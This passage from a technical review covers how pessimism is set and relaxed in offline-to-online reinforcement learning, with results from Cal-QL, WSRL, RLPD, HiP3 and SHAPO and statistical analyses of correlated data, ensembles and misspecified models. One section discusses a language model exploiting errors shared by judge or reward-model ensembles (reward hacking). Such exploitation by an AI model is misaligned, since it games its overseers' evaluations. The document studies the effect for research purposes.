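Pessimism limits the second part, which measures overestimation, but increases the first. The floor limits the first part to about V* − V^μ, so it helps most when the logged behaviour was good. In a maze with narrow data from a scripted controller, CQL's performance dropped and never recovered, while Cal-QL's didn't drop. With more varied data, the floor rarely took effect and the two methods performed alike.

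### Balancing old and new data

In *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021) studied which data the agent should train on. When an agent controlling a simulated running robot dropped its penalty and trained only on new data, its return fell from about 4,500 to below 3,000. Sampling at random from the old and new data together prevented the drop but slowed learning, because there was far more old data than new.

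To fix this, they train a network to estimate how much more common each record is in the new data than in the old. The agent then samples records in proportion to this ratio, so it reuses old records that resemble its current behavior. On three simulated manipulation tasks, the full method learned reliably within 40,000 to 80,000 further steps, while CQL trained on new data alone failed in some runs.

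The full method also starts from the average of several pessimistic value networks and applies no penalty during fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues found that the pessimistic starting values protected the agent. With ordinary estimates of the same policy's values, the return on one dataset fell to zero at one point. Pessimism can protect the agent here and still cause the drop described in Cal-QL because its effect depends on which values it lowers most. Low values for untried actions discourage the agent from switching to them, whereas low values for its usual actions encourage it to switch.

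### Warming up with the old policy

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, discard the old data completely. Their method, WSRL, has three steps:

1. Run the offline policy for 5,000 steps without changing it, and store the results.
2. Start online training from the offline policy and its value estimates.
3. Train on the stored and new results with a standard online algorithm that has no explicit penalty.

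In the small example, this means trying A many more times before considering a switch. It also counters what the researchers call a downward spiral. Pessimistic training leaves very low estimates for unfamiliar states and actions, and updates spread these errors back to states the agent had valued more accurately.

On a real robot arm that inserts pegs into a box, WSRL improved from 13 successes in 20 attempts to 20 in 20 after 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up. A method that learned from scratch with the old data had no successes after 50 minutes. In simulation, replacing the standard online algorithm with Cal-QL after the same warm-up slowed learning a lot. WSRL's performance still dropped at first, but it recovered quickly.

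### Adjusting the pull towards logged behaviour

Another approach weakens the pull towards logged actions according to how well the agent is doing. Zhao, Boney and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Behavior Cloning Regularization for Stable Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, change the strength α of this pull after each episode by

$$\Delta\alpha = K_P(R_{\text{avg}}-R_{\text{target}}) + K_D\max(0,\,R_{\text{avg}}-R_{\text{current}})$$

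and keep it between 0 and 0.4. R_avg is the recent average return, R_current is the latest return, and R_target is 1.05, roughly an expert's score. K_P and K_D set the speed of adjustment.

The pull weakens while returns are below the target, and fastest when they are lowest. It weakens five times as fast for an agent that averages 0.3 as for one that averages 0.9. This makes sense if a poor policy can't get much worse, but poor returns don't indicate that the agent's estimates are accurate. The second term tightens the pull when returns fall. Random variation also tightens it, because unlucky episodes increase the second term and lucky ones don't offset them.

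The automatic rule did slightly worse than hand-picked constants on only two of 12 simulated walking and running tasks. No single constant worked well on every dataset. Removing the pull worked well for a hopping robot trained on random data, but made performance collapse immediately when the data came from better policies. The rule requires a known target return, though substituting the largest possible reward per step times the episode length worked about as well in most tests.

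### Starting online learning without a penalty

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) avoids the transition by skipping offline training. Its method, RLPD, starts with an untrained agent and draws half of every training batch from old data and half from new. On a task where a robot hand opens a door, RLPD scored 2.5 times as high as the best earlier method.

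RLPD has no explicit penalty, but it uses layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network and limits how large the estimated values can become for unfamiliar actions. When Ball and colleagues removed the normalisation and trained on only 22 expert demonstrations, the agent made no progress on any of the robot-hand tasks.

On many tasks, RLPD also updates its estimates using the lower of two networks' values. The lower value equals their average minus half their difference, so using it works like a penalty for disagreement. If the networks' errors are independent and normally distributed, the lower value is on average 0.56 standard deviations too low. On a large maze and a simulated humanoid, using a single network's value worked better, so even this mild pessimism can be excessive.

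An agent that starts from scratch, as RLPD does, acts badly at first. With the same number of updates per step, Cal-QL had less regret than RLPD, and its final performance was similar or better.

A more recent compromise keeps the offline policy but replaces its value network. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a fresh network estimated values more accurately throughout fine-tuning than a reused one, whose estimates stayed too low. The offline methods involved had no explicit penalty, and the paper attributes the low estimates to the many poor runs in the data. Switching off a penalty therefore doesn't remove all the pessimism a network has learned.

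### HiP3: a pool of policies with different levels of pessimism

*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes fine-tuning as a trade-off between preserving old knowledge and adapting to new data and argues that the best design depends on the situation. HiP3, the method in *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, trains many policies offline, ranging from pessimistic to optimistic, and waits until the online phase to choose among them.

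HiP3 gives each policy two scores, both from a learned model of the environment. One is the predicted return. The other is higher when the policy stays where the model is confident, and each simulated step contributes exp(−u/1.5), where u is the largest spread that any network in the model predicts. The method then works as follows:

1. Set five target ratios between the scores, from 9:1 in favour of predicted return to 1:9.
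2. Train a policy for each ratio. If its scores stray from the ratio, train only on the neglected score. Otherwise, look for changes that improve both.
3. Train more policies for slightly different ratios, starting from those already trained, and keep up to 100, favouring policies that no other beats on both scores.
4. Run each policy once in the online task, for at most 500 steps, and keep the best five.
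5. At every later step, let a bandit algorithm called LinUCB pick one of the five according to the current state. Only the chosen policy learns from that step.

LinUCB predicts the immediate reward of each policy k in state s and adds an allowance for uncertainty:

$$\omega\sqrt{s^{\top}A_k^{-1}s}$$

This allowance has the same form as the penalty for linear MDPs, but with a plus sign, so it favours policies that the agent has rarely tried in similar states. A_k starts as the identity matrix and grows by 0.05ss^⊤ whenever policy k acts. Each step counts as a twentieth of an observation, so the allowance shrinks more slowly.

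### When the optimistic policy wins

The HiP3 researchers tested whether the best level of pessimism depends on the task. They took one optimistic and one pessimistic policy from each of four pools and fine-tuned each separately for 100,000 steps, without switching. The changed tasks had stronger gravity, more friction, added noise and different rewards. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert.

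| Offline data | Same task, optimistic | Same task, pessimistic | Changed task, optimistic | Changed task, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner, random | 48.4 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 12.8 |
| Runner, mixed | 56.2 | 85.9 | 54.5 | 53.0 |
| Hopper, random | 45.7 | 100.6 | 74.2 | 31.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 78.6 | 102.2 | 86.5 | 37.7 |
| Average | 57.2 | 86.2 | 68.2 | 33.8 |

The pessimistic policy scored higher than the optimistic one in every comparison on the original task and lower in every comparison on the changed task, though once by only 1.5 points. The proposed explanation is that optimism encourages exploration beyond the old data, while pessimism keeps the agent where its model is reliable. That doesn't explain why the optimistic policy scored higher on the changed task than on the original in three of the four cases, even though the changes were meant to make the task harder. The comparison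 also has no error bars. The results are good evidence that a fixed level of pessimism can be wrong for a new task, but weaker evidence about the reason.

### Benchmark results and ablations

The main benchmark used 12 datasets for three simulated robots, with 100,000 steps of fine-tuning. MBPO learns a model of the environment without offline data. AWAC is an older method that stays close to logged actions.

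| Method | Same task | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| HiP3 | 88.6 | 77.3 |
| MBPO | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| Cal-QL | 65.7 | 44.3 |
| AWAC | 59.6 | 44.9 |

HiP3 scored best on seven datasets with the original tasks and nine with the changed tasks. On the three datasets that included expert behaviour, when the task stayed the same, it averaged 93, against 107 for AWAC and 105 for Cal-QL. Staying close to good data worked better there. When six tasks were changed even more, HiP3 averaged 66.1 and the next best method, WSRL, averaged 52.9.

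Several ablations help to explain the lead:

- A version with a single policy averaged 64.0 on the changed tasks. This is 13 points below HiP3 but already 20 above Cal-QL, so much of the lead over Cal-QL comes from other parts of the system, such as the learned model.
- On four changed tasks, a pool built from fixed weighted sums of the two scores averaged 62.6, against 82.1 for HiP3's own pool.
- LinUCB did better on most tasks than keeping one fixed policy or using bandit algorithms that ignore the state. A more flexible selector averaged 77.8 on the same four tasks.
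- Ranking the policies from offline data instead of trial runs lowered that average only to 78.4.

The last result matters because the trial runs can take up to 50,000 steps, which the 100,000-step budget doesn't include. HiP3 therefore interacted more with the new task than its competitors did, but this explains only a small part of its lead.

### Schedules tied to steps, returns and evidence

These experiments show that reducing pessimism can help, but they provide little direct evidence about how fast it should fall as the agent learns more about particular states and actions.

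| Method | What controls pessimism during fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Cal-QL | A fixed coefficient, with a floor under the values |
| Balanced replay | Training on a changing mix of old and new data |
| WSRL | A warm-up of 5,000 steps, then no explicit penalty |
| Zhao and colleagues' rule | Recent returns |
| RLPD | Disagreement between two networks, on many tasks |
| HiP3 | Rewards earned by policies that started at different levels |

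RLPD's pessimism can shrink as the networks come to agree, but Ball and colleagues didn't test whether it shrinks at the same rate as the error. HiP3 has a term that shrinks with experience, but it is an optimistic bonus for choosing between policies. The HiP3 paper reports that the selector's most frequently chosen policy accounted for 42 per cent of steps on average. That figure doesn't show whether the selector moved from pessimistic to optimistic policies as data accumulated.

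In WSRL, warming up with new data worked better than starting with the same number of old records, because the new records came from the situations the agent was about to face. The number of records alone therefore can't determine when it is safe to drop the penalty.

Two other approaches come closer to a schedule based on evidence. *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains one value function for many confidence levels and uses the history of observations to choose the level while the agent acts. This method outperformed existing conservative methods on several tasks with discrete actions. *Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues for drawing from a posterior instead of always acting on a high or low estimate. The draws vary less as the posterior narrows, provided the posterior is reliable.

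To test directly whether the penalty depends on evidence, researchers could train agents for the same number of steps and vary how much of their new data concerns the uncertain actions. If it does, the penalty should fall only for the agents that have learned about those actions.

### Harm during training

The experiments mostly measured lost reward. The regret metric in Cal-QL includes poor performance throughout fine-tuning, which makes it more informative than a final score, but a robot that stands still gets much the same regret as one that damages itself.

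The HiP3 study also measured the early drop in performance. On four original tasks, the average drop was 7.9 for HiP3 and 3.4 for Cal-QL. On the changed tasks, it was 12.7 for HiP3 and 13.4 for Cal-QL. HiP3 took a median of 12,000 steps to return to its starting performance, and the slowest of its 24 runs took 38,000. The researchers suggest keeping the offline policy as a fallback or delaying large updates. They did not count falls, collisions or other harmful events.

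Work on safe reinforcement learning treats harm separately, by giving the agent explicit limits. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) warns that starting from an offline policy and its value estimates can hinder learning under such limits. *FOSP* (2024) reports that an agent fine-tuned with online safety algorithms often performs worse at first and violates the limits. Its method freezes the offline policy and trains a new policy that gradually learns from the frozen one.

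*Failure-Aware RL* (2026) adds a recovery policy for real robots. If the predicted cost of an action exceeds a safety threshold, the recovery policy chooses a different action. This lets the designer relax pessimism about reward without relaxing the safety threshold, but the cost prediction must be accurate in situations the robot hasn't encountered.

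## When the sample count overstates what has been learned

In the fine-tuning experiments, new records protected an agent better than the same number of old ones, so datasets of the same size can contain different amounts of information. A penalty that falls as 1/√n ignores this difference because it counts every observation as entirely new. If the observations partly repeat each other, the penalty can fall below the real error.

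### Effective sample size

A robot that records its position fifty times a second learns little from each new reading. Suppose the correlation between successive observations is r, and between observations k steps apart it is r^k. For large n, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+2r+2r^2+\dots\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

where σ² is the variance of a single observation. The average is therefore only as accurate as one from

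$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

independent observations. This number is the effective sample size. The table shows what happens to 10,000 observations if the agent uses an ordinary one-sided 95 per cent bound, 1.645 standard errors below the average, and ignores the correlation.

| Correlation r | Effective sample size | True standard error ÷ nominal | Bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1 | 95% |
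| 0.5 | 3,333 | 1.7 | 83% |
| 0.9 | 526 | 4.4 | 65% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 14.1 | 55% |

At r = 0.9, the bound lies only 0.38 true standard errors below the average. At r = 0.99, the penalty has almost no effect, because the bound lies below the truth only slightly more often than an estimate with no penalty, which would do so half the time.

If r stays the same, the penalty still falls at the right rate but is too small by a constant factor. Multiplying c by 4.4 would fix it at r = 0.9. *Uncertainty estimation for molecular dynamics and sampling* (2020) applies a correction of this kind to groups of models that predict the energies of atoms. It notes that the spread of their predictions is usually too narrow, partly because the training points aren't independent, and rescales the spread by a single factor.

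A constant factor fails if the correlation rises during training, as it may when the agent settles into a routine. Suppose the first 10,000 observations have a correlation of 0.9 and the next 10,000 have a correlation of 0.99. The plain average of all 20,000 has an effective sample size of 184, compared with 526 for the first batch alone, because the second batch's average is much noisier but gets half the weight. The nominal penalty falls by 29 per cent while the true standard error rises by 69 per cent.

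### Pessimism about the policy's own parameters

*SHAPO* uses the sample count to set pessimism about the policy itself. The method is for safe exploration, where the agent should do little harm while it learns as well as afterwards. The policy is a neural network with parameters θ, and training tries to raise reward minus a multiple of cost, where cost measures unsafe events such as falls. An ordinary update computes the gradient, which is the direction of steepest improvement, and moves the parameters a limited distance. SHAPO computes the gradient somewhere else:

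1. Compute the gradient g at the current parameters θ₀.
2. Find the shift ε that makes the estimated objective worst, while keeping the shifted policy within a KL divergence δ of the current one.
3. Compute the gradient again at θ₀ + ε.
4. Return to θ₀ and update it using this second gradient.

In a simplified case with normally distributed actions and a radius δ of 0.005, an action three standard deviations from the mean has 30 per cent more influence on the update than usual if it turned out worse than average, and 24 per cent less if it turned out better. At a radius of 0.0001, the setting that most often worked best in the experiments, both changes are only about 4 per cent.

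The radius has a statistical meaning. If the parameters are estimated from n independent samples, the Bernstein-von Mises theorem suggests treating them as normally distributed around θ₀ with covariance F⁻¹/n. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the policy's action probabilities respond to changes in the parameters. A small shift ε changes the objective by about g^⊤ε, which has a standard deviation of √(g^⊤F⁻¹g/n) under this distribution. The α-percentile of the change is z_α times this standard deviation, where z_α is −1.645 for the 5th percentile.

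Many shifts would lower the objective to that percentile. The most probable of them is the one with the smallest ε^⊤Fε:

$$\varepsilon=\frac{z_\alpha}{\sqrt{n\,g^\top F^{-1}g}}\,F^{-1}g$$

For small shifts the KL divergence is about ½ε^⊤Fε, and substituting this ε gives

$$\delta=\frac{z_\alpha^2}{2n}$$

The 1/n rate is correct for a KL radius, and the shift itself shrinks as 1/√n. In robust planning, some intervals also narrow as 1/N, but that rate is not correct for them.

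### Results on four tasks

The researchers added SHAPO to four existing algorithms for safe learning: CPO, CRPO, PIDLag and SauteRL. In two tasks, a simulated robot had to reach a goal or press buttons in the right order while avoiding hazards, and training lasted 10 million steps. In the other two, a four-legged and a two-legged robot had to run without falling, and training lasted 5 million steps. SauteRL needs an allowance for safety violations, so the researchers left it out of the running tasks, where no falls were allowed.

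Over five training runs per setting, SHAPO consistently improved safety, reward or both. SauteRL already had the lowest cost rate on the goal task, and adding SHAPO reduced it further without lowering reward. SHAPO also lowered the cost of the worst episodes. In a separate test without cost limits, it helped the two running robots that can fall but did little for a third that can't.

SHAPO also perturbs the network that estimates values. Perturbing only that network improved reward on the goal and button tasks but didn't make exploration safer, whereas perturbing only the policy did.

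### Fixed percentile or fixed radius

Turning the formula into a schedule requires a value for n. The researchers use n_t, the number of state-action pairs the agent has collected so far, and compare two schedules. With a fixed percentile, the radius falls in proportion to 1/n_t. With a fixed radius δ, the implied percentile is Φ(−√(2n_tδ)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

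| Samples | Radius at the 5th percentile | Percentile implied by a radius of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00135 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.000135 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 0.0000135 | 4 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000135 | 1 in 10⁴⁵ |

At the 5th percentile, the radius drops below 0.00001 after about 135,000 samples, which is 1.4 per cent of a 10-million-step run. The researchers searched a range of radii that started at 0.00001, and they found that a very small radius makes SHAPO behave like the unmodified algorithm. If successive samples had a correlation of 0.9, the correct radius would be 19 times as large and would take about 2.6 million samples to fall below 0.00001.

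Yet both schedules beat unmodified PIDLag on the goal task, so the experiment shows that the radius collapses, but not that the collapse does harm. The fixed-percentile schedule did well at both 1 and 40 per cent. At 40 per cent, the radius falls below 0.00001 after about 3,200 samples, so pessimism about the policy was negligible for almost the whole run. Perhaps a little caution at the start was enough. Some of the benefit may also have come from perturbing the value network, which doesn't depend on this radius.

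The researchers prefer the fixed radius and argue that pessimism should rise during training. They reason that low pessimism lets the agent explore early on, while high pessimism protects it later, once it has better estimates of what is unsafe. This is hard to accept for a method meant to prevent harm during training, because the agent's estimates are worst at the start. In an appendix to the same paper, they recommend lowering the radius as experience grows because the estimates deserve more trust.

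The supposed rise in pessimism also depends on counting every sample as independent. A percentile of one in 10⁴⁵, which nobody would deliberately choose, mostly reflects how poorly n_t measures independent evidence.

A fixed radius has a better justification. A radius of 0.0001 corresponds to the 5th percentile for about 13,500 independent samples. These algorithms compute each update from data gathered by the current policy, so old data affect it only through the current parameters. If the amount of relevant evidence therefore stays roughly constant, a fixed radius keeps the percentile roughly constant too. The researchers also give the practical reason that the effective sample size is hard to estimate in such tasks, whereas a designer can tune the radius directly. But tuning requires trial runs, which the designer wants to avoid in a dangerous environment.

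### Data gathered by the agent's own choices

An agent that chooses its own actions creates another kind of dependence, because earlier results determine how many trials each action gets. Suppose an action pays 1 or 0 with equal chance, and the agent abandons it after the first 0 or after two trials, whichever comes first. The recorded average is 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, so its expected value is 0.375, although the action is worth 0.5. If the agent instead stopped at the first 1, the average would be too high by the same amount. A bound built for a number of trials fixed in advance doesn't allow for this, but the confidence sequences described earlier do.

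*Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) studies how to learn a policy from such records. It assumes the learner knows the probability e_t with which the agent chose each action at step t. Dividing each reward by that probability removes the bias but adds noise, because a reward from a rarely chosen action gets a large weight. Over T steps, the weighted average for one action is roughly as precise as an average of T²/Σ(1/e_t) independent trials.

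| Chance of trying the action at step t | Trials in 10,000 steps | Worth | Trials in 1,000,000 steps | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 1/√t | 200 | 150 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 1/t | 10 | 2 | 14 | 2 |

In the last row, the weighted average never becomes more reliable, because a single late trial can outweigh all the earlier ones. In the middle row it improves, but taking 100 times as many steps reduces the error by a factor of only 3.2, whereas a penalty based on the total number of steps would fall by a factor of 10.

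One method chooses a policy by subtracting an allowance for error from each policy's estimated value, with the allowance set to cover every policy under consideration at once. Its loss provably falls as 1/√T if the agent kept choosing the best action in each situation with at least some fixed probability, however quickly the other actions became rare. If the best action also becomes rare, the guarantee improves more slowly.

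Weighting can't correct the data from a strictly pessimistic agent, because the agent always chooses the action it currently rates highest and so collects no new records of the others to reweight.

### Searching over many actions

A bound that is reliable for one action may fail when an agent searches through hundreds of actions for the one with the highest bound. In *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026) built a controller that starts up a simulated chemical reactor. It learns from 100 logged start-ups using a Gaussian process, a model that predicts an average return μ and a standard deviation σ for any action. Every 30 minutes, the controller searches for the action that maximizes μ − κσ minus a small penalty for abrupt changes.

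With κ = 3, the bound holds with probability 99.87 per cent if the model is right. This guarantee is pointwise, so it applies only to a single action fixed in advance. A simultaneous guarantee would cover every candidate, including the one the search selects. With 300 candidates, the union bound requires κ to be about 4.4 for the same level of confidence, and covering all 200 steps of a run raises it to about 5.5. These values of κ are larger than necessary because similar actions have similar errors, but Chan and colleagues accept that the 99.87 per cent applies neither to the search nor to the whole run.

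The penalty still made a large difference. Without it, 13 of 15 runs failed, while none of the 15 runs with κ = 3 did. In the failed runs, the controller raised the coolant temperature to its upper limit of 400 K, and the reactor overheated. The logged start-ups had kept the coolant between 340 and 344 K, so the model had no data near 400 K and predicted its default value there.

This success doesn't confirm the stated confidence level. No run failed at κ = 0.5 either, where the pointwise probability is only 69 per cent. A second model, which measured similarity between situations differently, failed in 12 of 15 runs at κ = 0.25 and needed κ = 3 to keep the reactor near the logged conditions after start-up. On held-out start-ups, each model's 95 per cent intervals contained 94 per cent of returns, so testing the models on logged actions did not reveal that one needed a much larger multiplier.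 Chan and colleagues also chose κ = 3 using the same three sequences of simulated measurement noise that they used for their reported results.

More searching calls for a larger penalty even if the data don't change. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a language model that writes K responses, of which the system keeps the one with the highest average score from a panel of automated judges. If the error in that average has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the winning score overstates the response's quality by at most

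$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

on average, leaving aside any error that is the same for every response to the prompt. This is 2.4 standard deviations for 16 responses and 3.3 for 256. The growth is slow, but a penalty that shrinks with n while K rises could still become too small.

### Ensembles whose members share errors

Averaging over more judges reduces v, but by less than their number suggests if they make the same mistakes. For J equally accurate judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, Afrin and Shihab give the effective number as

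$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 1.8 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation never raises that figure above two. The same calculation applies to an ensemble of value networks.

Shared errors also make disagreement a misleading measure of uncertainty. If each of J ensemble members has error variance σ² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, the expected variance of their predictions around their average is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. With five members, if ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.7 while σ² stays the same, this disagreement falls by 57 per cent, but the error variance of the average prediction rises by 73 per cent. A penalty based on disagreement would therefore shrink even though the less accurate average calls for a larger one.

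If every judge overrates a response by 0.2, their scores are exactly what they would be if the response were 0.2 better. Detecting this shared error takes outside evidence, such as a test that checks the answer.

Such errors are common in language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one benchmark, two models with no publicly stated connection agreed on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so using more accurate members doesn't necessarily make an ensemble's disagreement a better warning. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), ensembles of reward models were harder to exploit than single ones, especially if their members were pretrained with different random seeds. But a language model could still exploit errors that all the members shared.

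In reinforcement learning, the training method can make an ensemble's members depend on each other. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) showed in *Why So Pessimistic?* that the common practice of training every value network towards one shared pessimistic target can turn the penalty into a bonus. At each step, the algorithm subtracts the spread of the networks' estimates, and the result affects estimates for other situations because the networks generalise. If lowering the estimate in one situation raises it in another, the penalty becomes a bonus there. In 221 of 1,000 simulations, at least one pairing of situation and action received a bonus. If each network instead learns from its own estimates and the algorithm measures the spread at the end, the penalty can't be negative.

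Both versions with shared targets failed completely on AntMaze. With 64 independent networks, Ghasemipour and colleagues scored about 72 on the two large mazes, compared with 40 and 48 for the best earlier method they list. The independent and shared versions differed by two lines of code. More efficient ensembles, whose members share most of their parameters, failed in most settings on these mazes.

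### Measured cases of spread and error

A penalty based on an ensemble's spread is too small if the spread falls faster than the error. Some studies have measured this kind of overconfidence, though mostly outside reinforcement learning and without varying the amount of data.

The clearest case during training comes from chemistry. In *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026) trained ensembles of ten models on 50,000 molecular energies from a calculation that takes little compute, then fine-tuned them on 5,000 from an accurate one. Each model also predicted the variance of its own error. During fine-tuning, this predicted variance fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of the squared error on new molecules. Tolloso and colleagues suggest that the models learned the small errors they were making on their training data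 and wrongly predicted similar errors on other data. The calibration of the disagreement between models stayed comparatively stable, so the predicted variance shrank too fast but the ensemble spread did not.

Ensemble spread can nevertheless be far too small. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested an ensemble that predicts a robot's movements. After 100 simulated steps, the errors of independently trained members were 5.2 times as large as their spread implied. The truth fell within one standard deviation of the prediction 15 per cent of the time, instead of the expected 68 per cent. The released version, whose members share part of their network, was about twice as overconfident. These figures compare spread with error at a long prediction horizon, but they don't show how either changes with more data.

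In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), 80 per cent intervals computed from the spread of five networks' predictions contained only 20 per cent of outcomes. Part of this shortfall reflects overconfidence about the average outcome. The rest arises because individual outcomes also vary by chance, and disagreement between networks doesn't measure that variation.

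*On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials* (2023) found that, in models of silicon, the error for some crystal structures stayed large and almost constant while the ensemble's spread varied widely. The paper checked its observations at several training-set sizes. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) shows that disagreement between a learning agent's value networks generally falls during training, particularly relative to the rising values. On its own, that fall could mean either that the estimates have improved or that the networks have become more alike.

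How the spread changes with more data also varies between methods. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) that in image classifiers it usually follows a power of the dataset size, but not the 1/N rate that classical theory gives for the variance in simpler models. With one training method it rose. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) likewise found that measured epistemic uncertainty doesn't fall steadily as data increase. Young gives one reason why such measurements are hard to interpret. In one of the two training regimes covered by the proofs, the disagreement is left over from the networks' random starting weights, so doubling the scale of those weights quadruples the reported variance even with the same data.

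Results from language models suggest the opposite. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) divide a model's avoidable error into what they call the spread, which averaging over an ensemble removes, and the shared error, which remains because all the members have it. As models grow, the shared error falls faster than the spread. In one family of models, a tenfold increase in size reduced the spread by 37 per cent and the shared error by 53 per cent. In a set of small models trained on varying amounts of text, the spread changed little after an early phase. A penalty based on the spread would therefore stop falling even if further training continued to reduce the error.

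## Errors that more data do not remove

Correlated observations slow an agent's learning, but their average still approaches the true value. Other errors never shrink, however many observations the agent collects. After n trials of an action with true value μ, the estimate is

$$m = \mu + e + \text{sampling error}$$

The sampling error falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, but the remaining error e stays the same. This remaining error can come from a wrong model (a straight line fitted to a curve), a biased measurement (a sensor that reads high) or an environment that has changed since the agent collected its data.

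Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the remaining error, e, is 0.05, so the agent overestimates the action's value. After n samples, a 95 per cent penalty that allows only for sampling error is 1.645 × 0.5/√n, or about 0.82/√n. This penalty drops below e after about 271 samples. The typical error in the table is the root-mean-square error.

| Samples | Penalty | Typical error | Lower bound holds |
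|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.164 | 0.112 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.071 | 74% |
| 271 | 0.050 | 0.059 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.026 | 0.052 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.050 | almost never |

Between 271 and 10,000 samples, the penalty falls by a factor of six, but the typical error falls by only 14 per cent. A stricter confidence level only delays the problem. At 99.9 per cent, the penalty still drops below the error that more data do not remove after about 955 samples.

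The simplest remedy is to give the penalty a floor. If the designer knows that the remainder is at most 0.05, a penalty of 0.82/√n + 0.05 gives a bound that holds at least 95 per cent of the time. Like any penalty, the floor changes the agent's choice only if it differs between actions or the agent has a fallback of known value.

Suppose the fallback is worth 0.50 and the action is worth 0.47, but the biased estimate settles at 0.52. Without the floor, the agent switches to the action after about 1,700 trials and loses 0.03 a step from then on. With the floor, it stays with the fallback. But if the action were worth 0.54 and the estimate had no bias, the floor would keep the lower bound from ever rising above 0.49, and the agent would permanently give up 0.04 a step.

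### Why a posterior over wrong models still narrows

A Bayesian agent can make these errors too, because Bayes' rule only moves probability between the models that the agent considers. If they all fit the data badly, rescaling their probabilities to sum to one cancels out the shared failure, so the posterior does not show it.

Suppose an action's true success rate is 0.6, but the agent considers only two possible rates, 0.4 and 0.7, and initially treats them as equally likely. After 60 successes in 100 trials, the odds are about 350 to 1 in favour of 0.7. After 600 in 1,000, they are more than 10²⁵ to 1, so the agent is practically certain of a rate that is 0.1 too high.

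Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved a general version of this result in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. In the example, the divergence is 0.023 for a rate of 0.7 and 0.081 for a rate of 0.4. Each trial adds the difference, 0.058, on average to the log odds of 0.7 over 0.4.

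The posterior can also have the wrong width. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows that a misspecified model's posterior still becomes normal and narrows as 1/√n, but its credible sets may contain the closest model far too often or far too rarely. Its example is a model that assumes a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 2, a 95 per cent credible interval contains the true mean only 67 per cent of the time at large sample sizes. If it is 0.5, the interval almost always contains the mean. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) finds errors in both directions for hierarchical models too.

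A wrong interval width is easier to fix, because the agent can correct it with a constant multiplier estimated from the data. But the corrected interval is still centred on the closest model, so it doesn't account for the remaining difference between that model and the truth.

### Slowing the update

Sometimes the posterior doesn't settle on the best available model. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example in which a coin toss determines how each data point is generated. On heads, the input is a random number between −1 and 1 and the output is noise around zero. On tails, both are exactly zero. The best prediction is therefore zero everywhere.

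The learner averages over polynomials of degree 0 to 50, one of which gives the correct average output at every input. Its only wrong assumption is that the amount of noise is the same at every input. Yet after 100 points it predicts badly, because the posterior gives too much weight to complicated curves. A mixture of many curves can imitate noise that varies with the input, which no single curve in the model can do. The mixture therefore assigns higher probability to the data than the correct curve does, but predicts the average output less accurately.

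In a second experiment, the learner had up to 50 or 100 input variables, of which only four mattered. Half the data points were again exactly zero. Standard Bayesian averaging underestimated its own prediction error and recovered only at very large sample sizes.

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule:

$$\text{posterior} \propto \text{prior} \times \text{likelihood}^{\eta}$$

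With η = 0.4, a hundred observations count as much as 40 normally would. The SafeBayes algorithm chooses η by testing how well the posterior at each stage predicts the next data point. It chose about 0.4 in the polynomial example and predicted very well. In the second experiment, it did far better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and only slightly worse when the model was correct.

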